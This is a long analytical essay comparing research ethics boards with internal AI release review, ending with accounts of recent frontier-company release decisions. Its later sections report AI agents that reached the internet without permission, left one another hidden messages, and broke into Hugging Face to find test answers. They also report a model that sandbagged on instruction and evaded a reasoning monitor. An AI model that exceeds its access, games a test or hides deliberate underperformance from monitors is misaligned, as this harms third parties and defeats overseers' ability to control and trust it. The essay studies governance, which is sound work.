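In *Trust in the system*, Hedgecoe describes a deliberation at a British board he calls Northmoor. Researchers wanted to develop a survey of mental health inpatients and planned to contact people up to six times to get them to complete it. Amy, who led the discussion, thought the survey was a good idea in principle but objected that six attempts amounted to "hounding". She also complained that the researchers did not plan to send the patients a report of the results.

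Another member, Damien, could not believe that the project had received £250,000, and thought one questionnaire item seemed to ask patients whether they had slept with one another. Rose, the statistician, said that repeated contact could harm people with mental health problems. Amy noticed that the hospital would hand over names and addresses instead of sending out the questionnaires itself. She said she had felt more charitable that morning but had talked herself out of it, and she called the study a wicked waste of money.

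Frank, who was chairing, replied that the board could not refuse a study for wasting money. When Amy suggested calling it unsuitable so that the applicants would come back and talk, he repeated that "we need a reason". Amanda said the main reason was the repeated contact. Neil said this was not enough for a rejection, and Frank agreed. Rose then argued instead that the researchers had not properly justified doing the study at all. In the end the board gave it provisional approval, which meant the applicants had to supply more information or make minor changes before the chair or a small group signed it off.

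The members in this meeting held back because they needed a ground that would justify a refusal, not because they deferred to the applicants, who were absent. This requirement protected the researchers from being refused merely because members disliked their project. But it also meant that a board with several serious objections, none decisive alone, settled for the usual result. An advisory ethicist could have recorded all of Amy's doubts without having to decide whether they together justified a refusal.

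### Trusting the applicant

Hedgecoe observed 33 meetings of Northmoor and two other British boards in 2005 and 2006. Whether members knew the researcher made little difference when an application was straightforward, but it could decide the outcome when they had doubts. A member of the board at St Swithin's, a pseudonym for a famous teaching hospital, said they would never give a stranger the benefit of the doubt but might give it to someone they knew.

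St Swithin's approved one study that another board had rejected on safety grounds. The researcher wanted to give complex organic molecules to healthy volunteers, and the first board worried about the quality of the materials. Members at St Swithin's once had similar worries, but this researcher had applied to them so often that, as one said, they "got 'worn down'". They also knew that much more safety data existed than would fit in one application. They had probably become both better informed and tired of objecting. A release board that reviews one model after another from the same research team will also have difficulty separating the two.

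The same board refused a study proposed by a colleague its members trusted, an experienced senior nurse. He wanted to test monitoring equipment during heart attacks, with researchers in the room who might get in the way of the resuscitation. He assured the board that he would never let the research interfere with treatment. A member who knew him from intensive care had no doubts about him, but objected that "the study design should remove our need to know the individual involved". Other hospitals would also run the study, with staff the board had never met.

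The members believed the nurse and still said no, which is strong evidence that expert reviewers don't always give way to respected colleagues. Their reasoning would also apply to an AI model safeguard that works only as long as a particular team runs it carefully.

British boards usually invite applicants to the meeting. Members valued clear answers and willingness to listen, and some reacted badly to arrogance. One member recalled that a board might have passed a poor but harmless study if the researchers had not been so "cocky". Applicants did not have to agree to everything, and senior ones were better placed to negotiate because they knew the literature and had a reputation. Seniority helps even when a board can refuse approval, although applicants have to attend and argue their case.

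Hedgecoe also points out that the board trusts researchers on other people's behalf. If a researcher turns out to be careless, the volunteers suffer, not the members who approved the study.

### How boards describe their power

Many of the people Klitzman interviewed denied that their boards had much power, or thought it was small and justified. They said they were only following the regulations, or that their process was open and they held no grudges. Some felt besieged and disliked. Klitzman replies that boards interpret the same regulations differently, so they must have some discretion, and that they still have power even if they are open about it.

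Their sense of weakness was partly justified. Researchers who were unhappy about delays complained to the institution's leaders, who sometimes put pressure on the board. At one institution the board's chair also ran a department, and an interviewee said that this brought the board "less flack", which suggests that legal authority alone was not enough. Klitzman (2011), in *Members of the Same Club*, adds that members may want to help the applicant or may be competing with them, and often decide for themselves whether to withdraw from a case.

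Boards communicate most of their demands by letter. In *Justification and authority in institutional review board decision letters*, Clapp, Gleason and Joffe (2017) analysed letters from American boards that oversaw biomedical and health research, to see how often the boards gave reasons and what kind. The boards frequently gave none, and they often left the ethical concern unstated or presented it as a replacement of standard wording, a procedural instruction or a request for missing information. The authors conclude that the boards' authority rests mainly on their position as bureaucratic gatekeepers.

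Some of those requests are what they seem. *Avoiding & Responding to the Most Common IRB Application Stipulations* (Merrill, Themelis and colleagues, 2019), a presentation for researchers at Boston University's medical campus, lists inconsistent information as the main source of demands and missing information as the second. But a board might also worry that a doctor's own patients would feel unable to refuse, and write only "replace the second paragraph with the standard text". The researcher would make the change without learning what the problem was, and might put the same pressure on patients in conversation. A board with binding power can avoid an argument this way because it doesn't need to persuade the researcher.

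### From faculty committee to compliance office

The sociologist Sarah Babb served on the board at Boston College and found that she did not have to master the regulations, because the staff did that. Babb explains in *Regulating Human Research* that until the late 1990s, most boards were committees of faculty volunteers with an unpaid chair and one clerical assistant. They took ethics seriously but often paid little attention to the letter of the rules. After a series of research scandals, federal regulators began to discipline prominent institutions, and universities and medical centres hired professional staff. By 2007, more than half of survey respondents had at least three full-time staff members in their offices.

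Staff, some of whom are voting members, now decide which studies are exempt from review and tell researchers what to change before the board sees an application. Faculty still discuss the riskiest studies, but most decisions are made without a full board meeting.

The federal office that oversaw these boards had 22 employees when Babb visited, and there were more than ten thousand boards. It could not set ethical precedents, so its audits mainly checked whether a board had followed the required procedures and documented it. This gave institutions a good reason to hire people who would complete every form correctly, and much less reason to improve the boards' discussions. The outside audit of Anthropic's procedures could have the same effect on the company.

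Babb sees practical benefits in the change, because full-time staff apply complicated rules better than volunteers and can make review faster and cheaper. *Scientific ritual*, a study of boards for clinical trials in Israel, is more critical. It describes physician-scientists who guard their profession's independence while ethical discussion shrinks to checking forms. On this account, routine and deference reinforce each other, because outsiders who spend a meeting on paperwork have little time to question the science.

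Institutions can also pay a commercial board to do the review. In 2018 the largest one charged $1,864 per study plus $1,076 for each principal investigator, with extra fees for later changes. The median academic medical centre in the 2007 survey spent $781,224 a year on its own board, so buying reviews can look attractive. One chair told Klitzman that his institution had started using a commercial board to speed things up, although he thought other offices caused most of the delay.

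A commercial reviewer is less likely to be a colleague of the applicant, but its customer can take the next study elsewhere. This is a reason to worry about leniency but not evidence of it, since a firm that approved a dangerous study could also lose customers. The think tank IFP wants to let federally funded researchers choose among accredited boards, arguing that competition would make the boards more accountable. It might, but researchers could also use the choice to avoid a strict board.

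### One study, several answers

Stark gave 18 boards the same hypothetical proposal, for a study of whether companies screened former prisoners differently by race. Their responses were "very different". All 18 worked from the same federal rules, so the differences came from how each board read them. But the exercise involved no real volunteers or deadlines, and boards might take more care over an actual application.

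Boards have also reached different decisions on real studies. Of the two British boards that considered the study of organic molecules, one rejected it and one approved it. In New Zealand, a regional committee gave a study full approval in March 2008. *Obstacles to researching the researchers* recounts that two months later the University of Otago's own committee still disapproved because of the lack of informed consent. The university committee conceded that the researchers had the authority to proceed, but refused to take any ethical responsibility for the result. Research ethics boards can usually stop a study, but this one, like a hospital ethicist, could only object, which it did in writing.

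*Institutional Review Board Assessment* defends some variation between boards as the natural result of asking small groups to settle hard ethical problems. Local conditions can also differ, since one hospital may have resuscitation equipment that another lacks. But when the risks are the same everywhere, a volunteer's protection should not depend on which board has a free slot. The study of organic molecules went to a different board the first time because that board had one.

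In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health began to expect a single board to review most of the multi-site studies it funds. This spares researchers contradictory demands, but it also removes the second opinion that would reveal an odd decision. An AI company with a single release board also lacks that second opinion.

### The complaint about harmless research

Many researchers think that boards obstruct work that could hardly hurt anyone. In a 2006 address to fellow scholars of law and society, Malcolm Feeley got a huge laugh by saying that graduate students on his campus called the boards "Committees for the Prevention of Research on Human Subjects". He argued that boards force changes on low-risk studies before they begin, often judge the merit of the research as well as its ethics, and leave researchers with little recourse. He also thought this discouraged scholars from using their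 work to criticise those in power. *Research approvals iceberg* describes a "low-key" study in England that needed the approval of 89 professionals, though ethics review was only part of that process.

Stark agrees that researchers' frustration is often justified, but she disputes that the rules were meant only for those who inject people with dangerous substances. From the 1960s, officials also wanted to protect people's right not to be studied, even where nobody expected any harm. For example, someone may not want to answer a questionnaire about their sex life, even if it is physically safe. Stark recommends changing local practice. She saw the most useful reviews at universities that recruited frustrated researchers as board members and got applicants and reviewers to talk before the board acted. Ken, a statistician who had joined a board to "set these people straight", ended up thinking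 that both sides had a lot to learn.

Defenders of the boards add that nearly all the obviously unethical studies have disappeared, so boards are mainly useful for improving acceptable ones. It is hard to tell how much they improve them. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found 198 papers on ethics review, of which 74% assessed administrative processes and only seven studied research participants. Researchers can see the problems that delays cause more easily than the injuries that review prevents, because nobody can identify the volunteers who would have been hurt.

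### What binding power changes

A study can't start until the board approves it, whereas a surgeon's plan goes ahead by default even if an ethicist objects. The researcher therefore has to persuade the board, which weakens deference more than it weakens routinization or conflict avoidance. The nurse at St Swithin's had expertise, seniority and the members' confidence, but these weren't enough. Applicants with a good reputation get an easier hearing, but they still need approval.

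Binding power has a more mixed effect on conflict avoidance. Members do refuse applications, and anonymity makes this easier, but they much prefer to ask for changes, often without explaining them. In *Ethical concerns in suicide research*, several members of Australian boards said their goal was to get applications approved. That can mean that the board works patiently with a researcher until the study is safe, or that it has stopped considering refusal. It is hard to tell which without seeing the first draft of the application.

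The power to refuse approval doesn't keep a board's decisions from becoming routine, and may make them more routine. A board that can stop other people's work has to be able to defend its decisions, and decisions that follow a form and a precedent are the easiest to defend. Federal audits then reinforce the routine by rewarding the paperwork.

The power to refuse explains only part of the difference between the boards and hospital ethicists. Researchers must submit their studies even if nobody objects to them, and the board has legal backing under federal law when a professor complains to the dean. Even if a hospital made its ethicist's advice binding, the ethicist would still not hear about disputes that nobody reported.

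## Interviews with people who review AI inside companies

Reviewers inside an AI company lack the legal backing of a research ethics board. They work for the same company as the team whose product they review, and the company usually wants to sell that product.

Researchers have interviewed people whose jobs are similar to those of release board members, mostly at ordinary technology companies, banks and healthcare organisations. No researcher appears to have published observations of a release board at work in a company that builds the most advanced AI models (a "frontier company").

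### Why the evidence is thin

Most AI safety research is about models. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that only about 1% studied people. There is more research on "responsible AI", which covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies, while only three used contextual inquiry, in which the researcher watches people while they work. So even outside the frontier companies, researchers have seldom watched an internal review take place.

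Staff at frontier companies have had strong reasons to say little. In May 2024 OpenAI was criticised for making departing employees promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. OpenAI has since dropped that policy, according to The Information. California's frontier AI act and the EU's AI Act now protect people who report wrongdoing, but those protections may not help a reviewer who has seen no wrongdoing and just wants to describe how a meeting went.

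The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has been running an anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover how companies evaluate concerns and what stops people from raising them. AIWI has promised a report but does not seem to have published one yet. Anonymity encourages people to answer but makes it hard to confirm where they work, so the survey includes questions that only an insider should be able to get right.

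Journalists have got closer to these employees than academics have. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report on workers' safety concerns. Qureshi recounts that the writer Jasmine Sun has gone to the industry's parties and conferences and held off-the-record interviews. This reporting is useful background on what employees believe, but it doesn't show what happens when a reviewer objects to a release.

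Other outsiders work mainly from documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the SAG, and Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority. The institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, bases its grades largely on public material and a survey that only five of the nine companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Its advice to OpenAI concerns a power that leadership has on paper and does not show how often leadership has used it.

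### Eight algorithm review boards

For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and non-profits. They approached 35 people, some at a conference on fairness in AI, so those who agreed to take part probably cared more about the subject than most of their colleagues. They looked for technical staff with practical experience of review, rather than executives who might know it only from policy documents.

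Eight of the 17 interviewees worked somewhere with an algorithm review board, an internal committee that oversees how the organisation develops and uses algorithms. The boards had different names, which Hadley and colleagues kept confidential.

| Sector | Who sat on the board | What it reviewed | How it decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, industry and non-profit representatives | Depended on the level of risk | No power to decide |
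| Technology | At least one technical and one sociotechnical member | Documentation | No power to decide |
| Health | One-third from leadership | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health | Ethics, privacy, security, legal, operational and clinical experts | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health | A regulatory expert, a biostatistician, an operational leader and others as needed | Everything | Co-chairs |
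| Health | Clinicians | Projects in development, on request | No power to decide |
| Finance (two boards) | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists | Everything, more closely at higher risk | Consensus |

The five boards that could refuse a project were all in health or finance, where organisations were already used to regulation and formal risk management. The only board at a technology company could not refuse projects, though one company can't represent a whole industry.

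Some boards reviewed a project at several checkpoints, which gave developers time to fix problems. One finance interviewee said that a low-risk model might get approval almost instantly and a complex one in two weeks to a month. In one health organisation, the process could take more than a year. Another board used to have developers present their reports in person, but switched to reviewing the reports without a meeting because scheduling had become too difficult. This saved time, but members could no longer question developers face to face.

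When Hadley and colleagues asked what makes internal AI oversight work, ten of the 17 interviewees mentioned fitting it into existing systems, such as a bank's risk management. Six mentioned support from leadership, which one summed up as "If your boss cares, you care." The most common obstacle was the tension between responsible AI and profit, which 13 people described. Seven said their colleagues saw oversight as a cost because it slowed development. Six had trouble enforcing decisions, especially where the board could not refuse a project.

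The interviewees gave opinions about success, but most could not say how they would measure it. Boards counted their reviews and approvals, and one finance organisation pointed to its lack of public failures, which could reflect luck as well as careful review. One interviewee said that responsible AI teams were often among the first to lose their jobs because standard performance measures missed the value of their work.

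Four interviewees worked where a single official could approve an algorithm. This made decisions faster and responsibility clearer, but people worried about overwork, conflicts of interest, the official's personality and what would happen when that person left. They thought a committee would avoid many of these problems. Anthropic, which relies on its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer instead of a committee, faces the same risks.

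### Getting access before the launch

Two other studies describe reviewers' daily work more fully. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on fieldwork and on interviews with 17 people at large technology companies who were responsible for ethics or had made it a personal mission. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight American technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Half came from social media companies and half from companies that sell technology to other businesses.

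All these interviews, including those by Hadley and colleagues, had taken place by the time Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. The reviewers they describe therefore mostly worked without capability thresholds or published release rules.

Many of the reviewers Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had to find their own work. One had been on a team with its own engineers, designers and product managers, and said, "We had all of that stuff, but we didn't have a product." The team had to persuade other teams to let it examine their products. Those who agreed often had a personal interest in ethics and some time to spare, so the products reviewed weren't necessarily the riskiest. Reviewers ran workshops and built contacts to get invited, much as hospital ethicists depend on physicians who are willing to call them.

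At some companies, review was optional at first, and reviewers went around "banging on virtual doors" until leaders agreed to require it. At one company it became another step before release, along with the privacy and security reviews. Product teams knew it was coming and had to think about possible harms in advance.

Reviewers need cooperation even when a review is compulsory. One reviewer could not get a version of the product that behaved as it would for customers, and had to write special software to collect its outputs. A frontier company's rules may guarantee that a model reaches the release board, but the board will still get much of its information from the people who built the model.

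Companies also tended to bring reviewers in late. One reviewer said that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end of development. Another was brought in before a major launch, given three months and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The reviewer received these instructions even though the company already had clear ethics guidelines and release procedures.

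Late in development, a reviewer can usually get only a quick fix. If a model produces abusive text because of its training data, the team can block certain words within a few days, but collecting better data might take months. One company added a list of blocked words before publicly demonstrating new products, and the list broke other systems. Reviewers sometimes asked only for what was still possible, which made them easier to work with but left the original problem unfixed.

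### Making a business case

Reviewers who could not give orders had to persuade product teams to care. Ahlawat and colleagues found three arguments that worked: the law might require a change, the change would improve the product, or the company was already in a public crisis. The legal argument was the strongest. One interviewee said that a lawyer calling something a legal requirement would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".

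Safety and business interests often coincide. Customers don't want a chatbot that invents facts or insults them, and a reviewer can point this out without giving up any principles. Harms that don't threaten sales or break a law are harder to address. A product manager who worked on fairness said that when there was no legal risk and a major downside for the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Some teams had shifted mainly to legal compliance and had little time left for other concerns, such as helping users understand a system's decisions.

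Catastrophic misuse of AI could mostly hurt people who never bought the product, so the argument about product quality is weak where frontier safety reviewers would need it most. Their legal argument is stronger than in 2023 because California and the EU now have rules on severe AI risks, but a lawyer may still conclude that either decision would be legal.

Metcalf and colleagues trace the need for a business case to three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: talented people can handle any problem, technology can solve social problems, and the market rewards the best products. A research leader told them that reviews had to add value. If a review was only a roadblock, the leader said, people "literally won't do it, because they don't have to". An executive worried that following rules nobody else followed would put a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic later wrote versions of that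 argument into their safety frameworks.

The belief in talent affects who gets to define a risk. Companies sometimes treated engineers as the best judges of whether a hypothetical harm was technically realistic, which left the engineers free to dismiss it. Engineers know more about what their system can do, but "realistic" can also mean "likely enough to worry about", which is partly a moral judgement.

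### More changes than refusals

In one dispute that Ahlawat and colleagues describe, an ethics team reviewing a generative AI product wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it considered the feature an exciting one to sell. After some argument, it kept the disputed feature but accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice about other parts of the system.

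The ethics team had made the product safer and could have reported that as a success, but it had lost on the question it was arguing about. This review could still score well in a study that counted how many recommendations the product team accepted.

Reviewers had the most control over identifying and measuring problems, because a measurement doesn't stop anybody from launching. One team got a fairness measure added to its company's system for testing product changes. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," a participant said. When reviewers and product teams disagreed about what to fix before a launch, they often spread the fixes over several releases. Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that ethics practices were still significantly decoupled from what happened to products.

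Many of the reviewers agreed that the final decision should not be theirs. The person who had been given three months was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still believed that product managers should decide, since they also had to consider cost and usefulness. These reviewers saw their job as providing information. That view is reasonable, but it also means they defer to others, so giving them a veto might change less than expected.

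The interviews contain some evidence that review had real influence. At companies with established procedures, reviewers could require essential changes before a release. Some senior leaders read the documents closely and asked whether teams had selected favourable data. Reviewers had much more control during elections or public scandals, and some of the fixes they introduced in those periods lasted.

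Interviews may also miss refusals. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, and a team that drops a risky idea early may leave nothing for a reviewer to remember. This secrecy also hurts the companies, because they can learn from one another's public failures but not from a rival's undisclosed decision to stop.

Metcalf and colleagues also compare the technology industry with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures responsibly but gradually came to accept evidence of danger as normal. NASA had a clear list of intolerable outcomes, such as loss of life, while technology companies in 2019 had no formal equivalent. Frontier companies now have capability thresholds that serve this purpose for certain harms, though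 NASA's list did not prevent the Challenger disaster.

### More formal reviews since 2023

More recent research suggests that review has become a more regular part of the job. In a literature review, Deng and colleagues found that studies before 2023 typically described a few committed individuals improvising, while later ones describe specialised roles and standard procedures. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they had noticed companies taking AI ethics more seriously. Some companies now include good documentation in employees' performance targets. Five of the literature review's nine authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI, but they report many continuing failures as well as progress.

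*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) shows how specialised the work can be. Its four industry participants worked at or with the same e-commerce platform. One managed the procedures for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and reported to leadership on how well the procedures worked. Another checked AI systems against company policy and rated the severity of reported failures. These people no longer have to define their own jobs, but someone who rates failures against a policy is not necessarily in a position to question whether the company should build the product.

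Deng and colleagues cite studies of finance, healthcare and human resources in which organisations required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Practitioners also worried that documentation could turn into a compliance exercise. Review may therefore have become more perfunctory as it became more common.

### Eli Lilly's bioethics committee

Drug and biotechnology companies set up internal ethics bodies well before AI companies did. In *Assessing Corporate Bioethics*, Brian (2012) studied three of them through more than 40 interviews with executives, scientists and committee members. Eli Lilly's was the most like a release board, because most of its members were employees and it advised on the company's own research.

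The committee grew out of a 1996 Wall Street Journal report that Lilly had recruited homeless people, many of them heavy drinkers, for early drug trials. Lilly hired four outside ethicists to investigate. They interviewed staff, trial volunteers and groups that helped the homeless, and concluded that recruiting homeless people was not unethical in itself. They also suggested counselling and job training for volunteers, which Lilly did not provide. In 1999 Lilly created the bioethics committee, made up of senior employees, and invited two of the four ethicists to join. Critics cite the ethicists' published article as an example of a company buying the advice it wanted, although some of the people the ethicists interviewed had been quite critical of Lilly.

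The early enthusiasm faded, and meetings became irregular. A new chief medical officer took over as chair in 2008 but decided that the committee needed more time than he could give it. He passed the job to the head of patient safety, who hired a full-time bioethicist. The bioethicist sorted requests into three levels. She and the chair handled the simpler ones, the internal committee met monthly to discuss broader questions, and the outside ethicists joined every quarter for the hardest. In the first year, thirteen requests went no further than the first level. This left the committee more time for difficult cases, but an employee decided which cases the outside ethicists would see.

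The committee could only advise. Its chair thought this made people less afraid to consult it, and said nobody would feel good about ignoring an ethics committee. Lilly sent a feedback survey to 18 people who had asked for advice. Only five replied, and all were satisfied and said they had followed the advice. With so few replies, we can't tell whether people who disliked the advice ignored it.

One of the committee's proudest achievements was a policy paper on stem cell research, which a Lilly scientist had asked for and helped revise. The chief medical officer was less sure of its value, because Lilly did little stem cell research and most of the people the policy affected had helped write it. He did not know whether it had changed anything they did.

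The committee stayed out of marketing altogether. One of its outside ethicists, Tom Beauchamp, considered this unfortunate because "most of the ethical conflicts are about marketing". Nearly a decade after the committee was formed, Lilly received what was then the largest criminal fine in US history, for promoting its antipsychotic drug Zyprexa for unapproved uses. The committee can hardly be blamed for decisions it was not allowed to examine, but Lilly could truthfully say that it had an ethics committee even though that committee could not review the conduct that led to the fine.

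Brian's other two cases show how much such a body can depend on one executive. The drug company SmithKline Beecham had a board of distinguished scholars who discussed broad trends in science. The board dissolved when its chair left. Advanced Cell Technology, a stem cell company, had outside advisers who said they could publish their disagreements with the company, but they relied on it to tell them what it was doing. They met less often after Michael West, the executive who had set up the board, left.

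## AI companies' own accounts of release decisions

Metcalf and colleagues found the technology industry secretive in 2019, but frontier companies have since publicly described several of their release decisions, usually in a blog post or system card, and have sometimes admitted embarrassing mistakes. However, the companies choose which decisions to describe, and they write after they know the outcome.

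### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was overly agreeable, flattering people and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, and on 2 May published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explained what had gone wrong.

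Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and in an A/B test the small number of users given the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to a new model to see how it behaves, reported that it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the danger of flattery before, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it. The tests that could block a launch were mostly about direct harm by malicious users.

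OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than a few experts' unease, and later described this as the "wrong call".

The disagreement resembled the one Anspach saw in intensive care, where a nurse's impression of a baby's eye contact counted for less than a brain scan. The numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The trial with real users then measured much the same thing, whether people liked the model, so only the testers were in a position to notice that a model people liked might still be a bad one.

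OpenAI did not say how many testers were uneasy, whether any of them asked for a delay, or who made the decision. The "we" in its account could mean a product manager or the chief executive. It is therefore unclear whether the testers argued their case and lost, or mentioned a doubt and left the decision to others.

The company promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if it could not measure them precisely and users liked the model. This gives testers' impressions some formal weight, although someone still has to decide when they are strong enough to stop a release.

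### The breach of Hugging Face

The Astra decision of 2026 began with problems in other models, which OpenAI was training for research in May and June and did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how copies of these models, working as separate agents, without OpenAI's permission found ways to reach the internet and to leave one another messages in an internal software store.

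Several people had a chance to act before the Hugging Face breach. An internal team noticed the messages and some of the internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents' message board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. The security team opened an incident the next day. It removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the store, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a test OpenAI had set them.

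The leaders who handled the July incident did not know the message board existed, or did not understand what it meant. OpenAI was still reviewing how that had happened when it published its account on 26 August. The company did not name anyone who had approved restarting the tests.

In this account, the staff who knew most about the problem treated it as an ordinary security matter, and what they knew did not reach the people who could have stopped the work. Nobody overruled a safety reviewer. A release board would have been little help, because the model was never meant for release and the important decision fell to whoever was on call that day.

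OpenAI later changed the rule for such decisions. In June, the staff on call needed a reason to stop. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Research ethics boards benefit from a similar default.

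### The argument over the Critical threshold

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion. Outside experts soon asked whether one of the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, without a person's help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, quotes three people who thought the models appeared to qualify or that OpenAI had to explain why they did not. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether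 OpenAI disputed the designation. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws.

Johnson also acknowledged possible counterarguments. It was unclear whether the flaws in the Hugging Face attack covered "all severity levels", and OpenAI could argue that a Critical model would have to gain deeper control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question but said it was conducting a thorough review, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

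A week after the first disclosure, OpenAI said that what it had called a "pre-release model" was a research prototype it had never intended to release and had since deactivated and encrypted. On 1 September OpenAI described Astra as the first model it was designating as Critical. This implies that it had not designated the prototype as Critical, but OpenAI did not explain why in the post. There may be a good reason, since breaking into one company is not obviously the same as defeating many well-protected systems.

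This was the second such dispute in six months. In February, experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. The company replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not demonstrated that ability. In both disputes, the company bound by the rule also interpreted it, and the critics had no one to appeal to.

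### From the August warning to the September release

Astra played no part in the Hugging Face breach. On 6 August OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of cybersecurity ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told a news outlet first.

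OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

Some of the slowdown was a response to the breach rather than to Astra's test results. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold, with safety research due to restart first. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures.

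On 1 September OpenAI announced in a single post that it had rated Astra Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Some of the evidence for the rating was mixed. In tests by OpenAI's own experts, Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI did not use Irregular's result to argue for a lower rating, although it could have.

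By then, however, the higher rating would no longer have stopped any work, so the duty to halt was never openly tested. OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards during August and restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation. The company can reasonably say that it slowed down before it was certain, which is better than waiting for proof. But some work on Astra continued throughout, and OpenAI's posts do not record when the safeguards became adequate or who first judged that they were.

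OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, which gives vetted defenders access to cyber tools. Paying customers were to get it "in the coming days", but without the most advanced cyber features, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### What is known of the Safety Advisory Group's part

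OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report. It states that the full report informed the SAG's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for Astra's public launch.

This sentence confirms that the SAG made a recommendation and leadership made the decision, as the framework provides, but it leaves out what the SAG recommended. The natural reading is that the SAG favoured release and leadership agreed. The SAG might also have asked for conditions, such as the limits on cyber features, and got some or all of them. But the sentence would also be true if the SAG had wanted a longer delay and leadership had rejected its advice.

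The SAG's role in August is less clear. Its job includes judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, but in the 7 August announcement OpenAI attributes the conclusion only to "us". After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI promised to review its findings with the SAG and the SSC once the investigation was complete. It also briefed the SSC regularly on the new security controls and their effects, so the directors on that committee knew about the breach and the resulting restrictions. It is unknown whether they questioned the launch date or had any disagreement to settle.

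### System cards as evidence of deliberation

The Astra system card discloses many findings unfavorable to OpenAI, including that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. In one test, OpenAI told the model to do badly on purpose and to hide this from a monitor that reads its written reasoning. The monitor caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all for the previous model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to hide its abilities in this way, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

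A reviewer could have seen these findings as a reason to wait. OpenAI responded that they came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitor, and that in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. This is a serious argument, but the passage gives only the company's final view and doesn't show whether anyone on the SAG disagreed.

The card also shows how much judgement goes into apparently technical results. OpenAI introduced three new tests of whether Astra could help experts design dangerous biological agents. It called setting pass marks for them "difficult" and chose provisional ones after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra stayed below the Critical mark on all three. A reviewer who only compared scores with pass marks would have had nothing to object to, because the difficult decision was where to set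 the marks.

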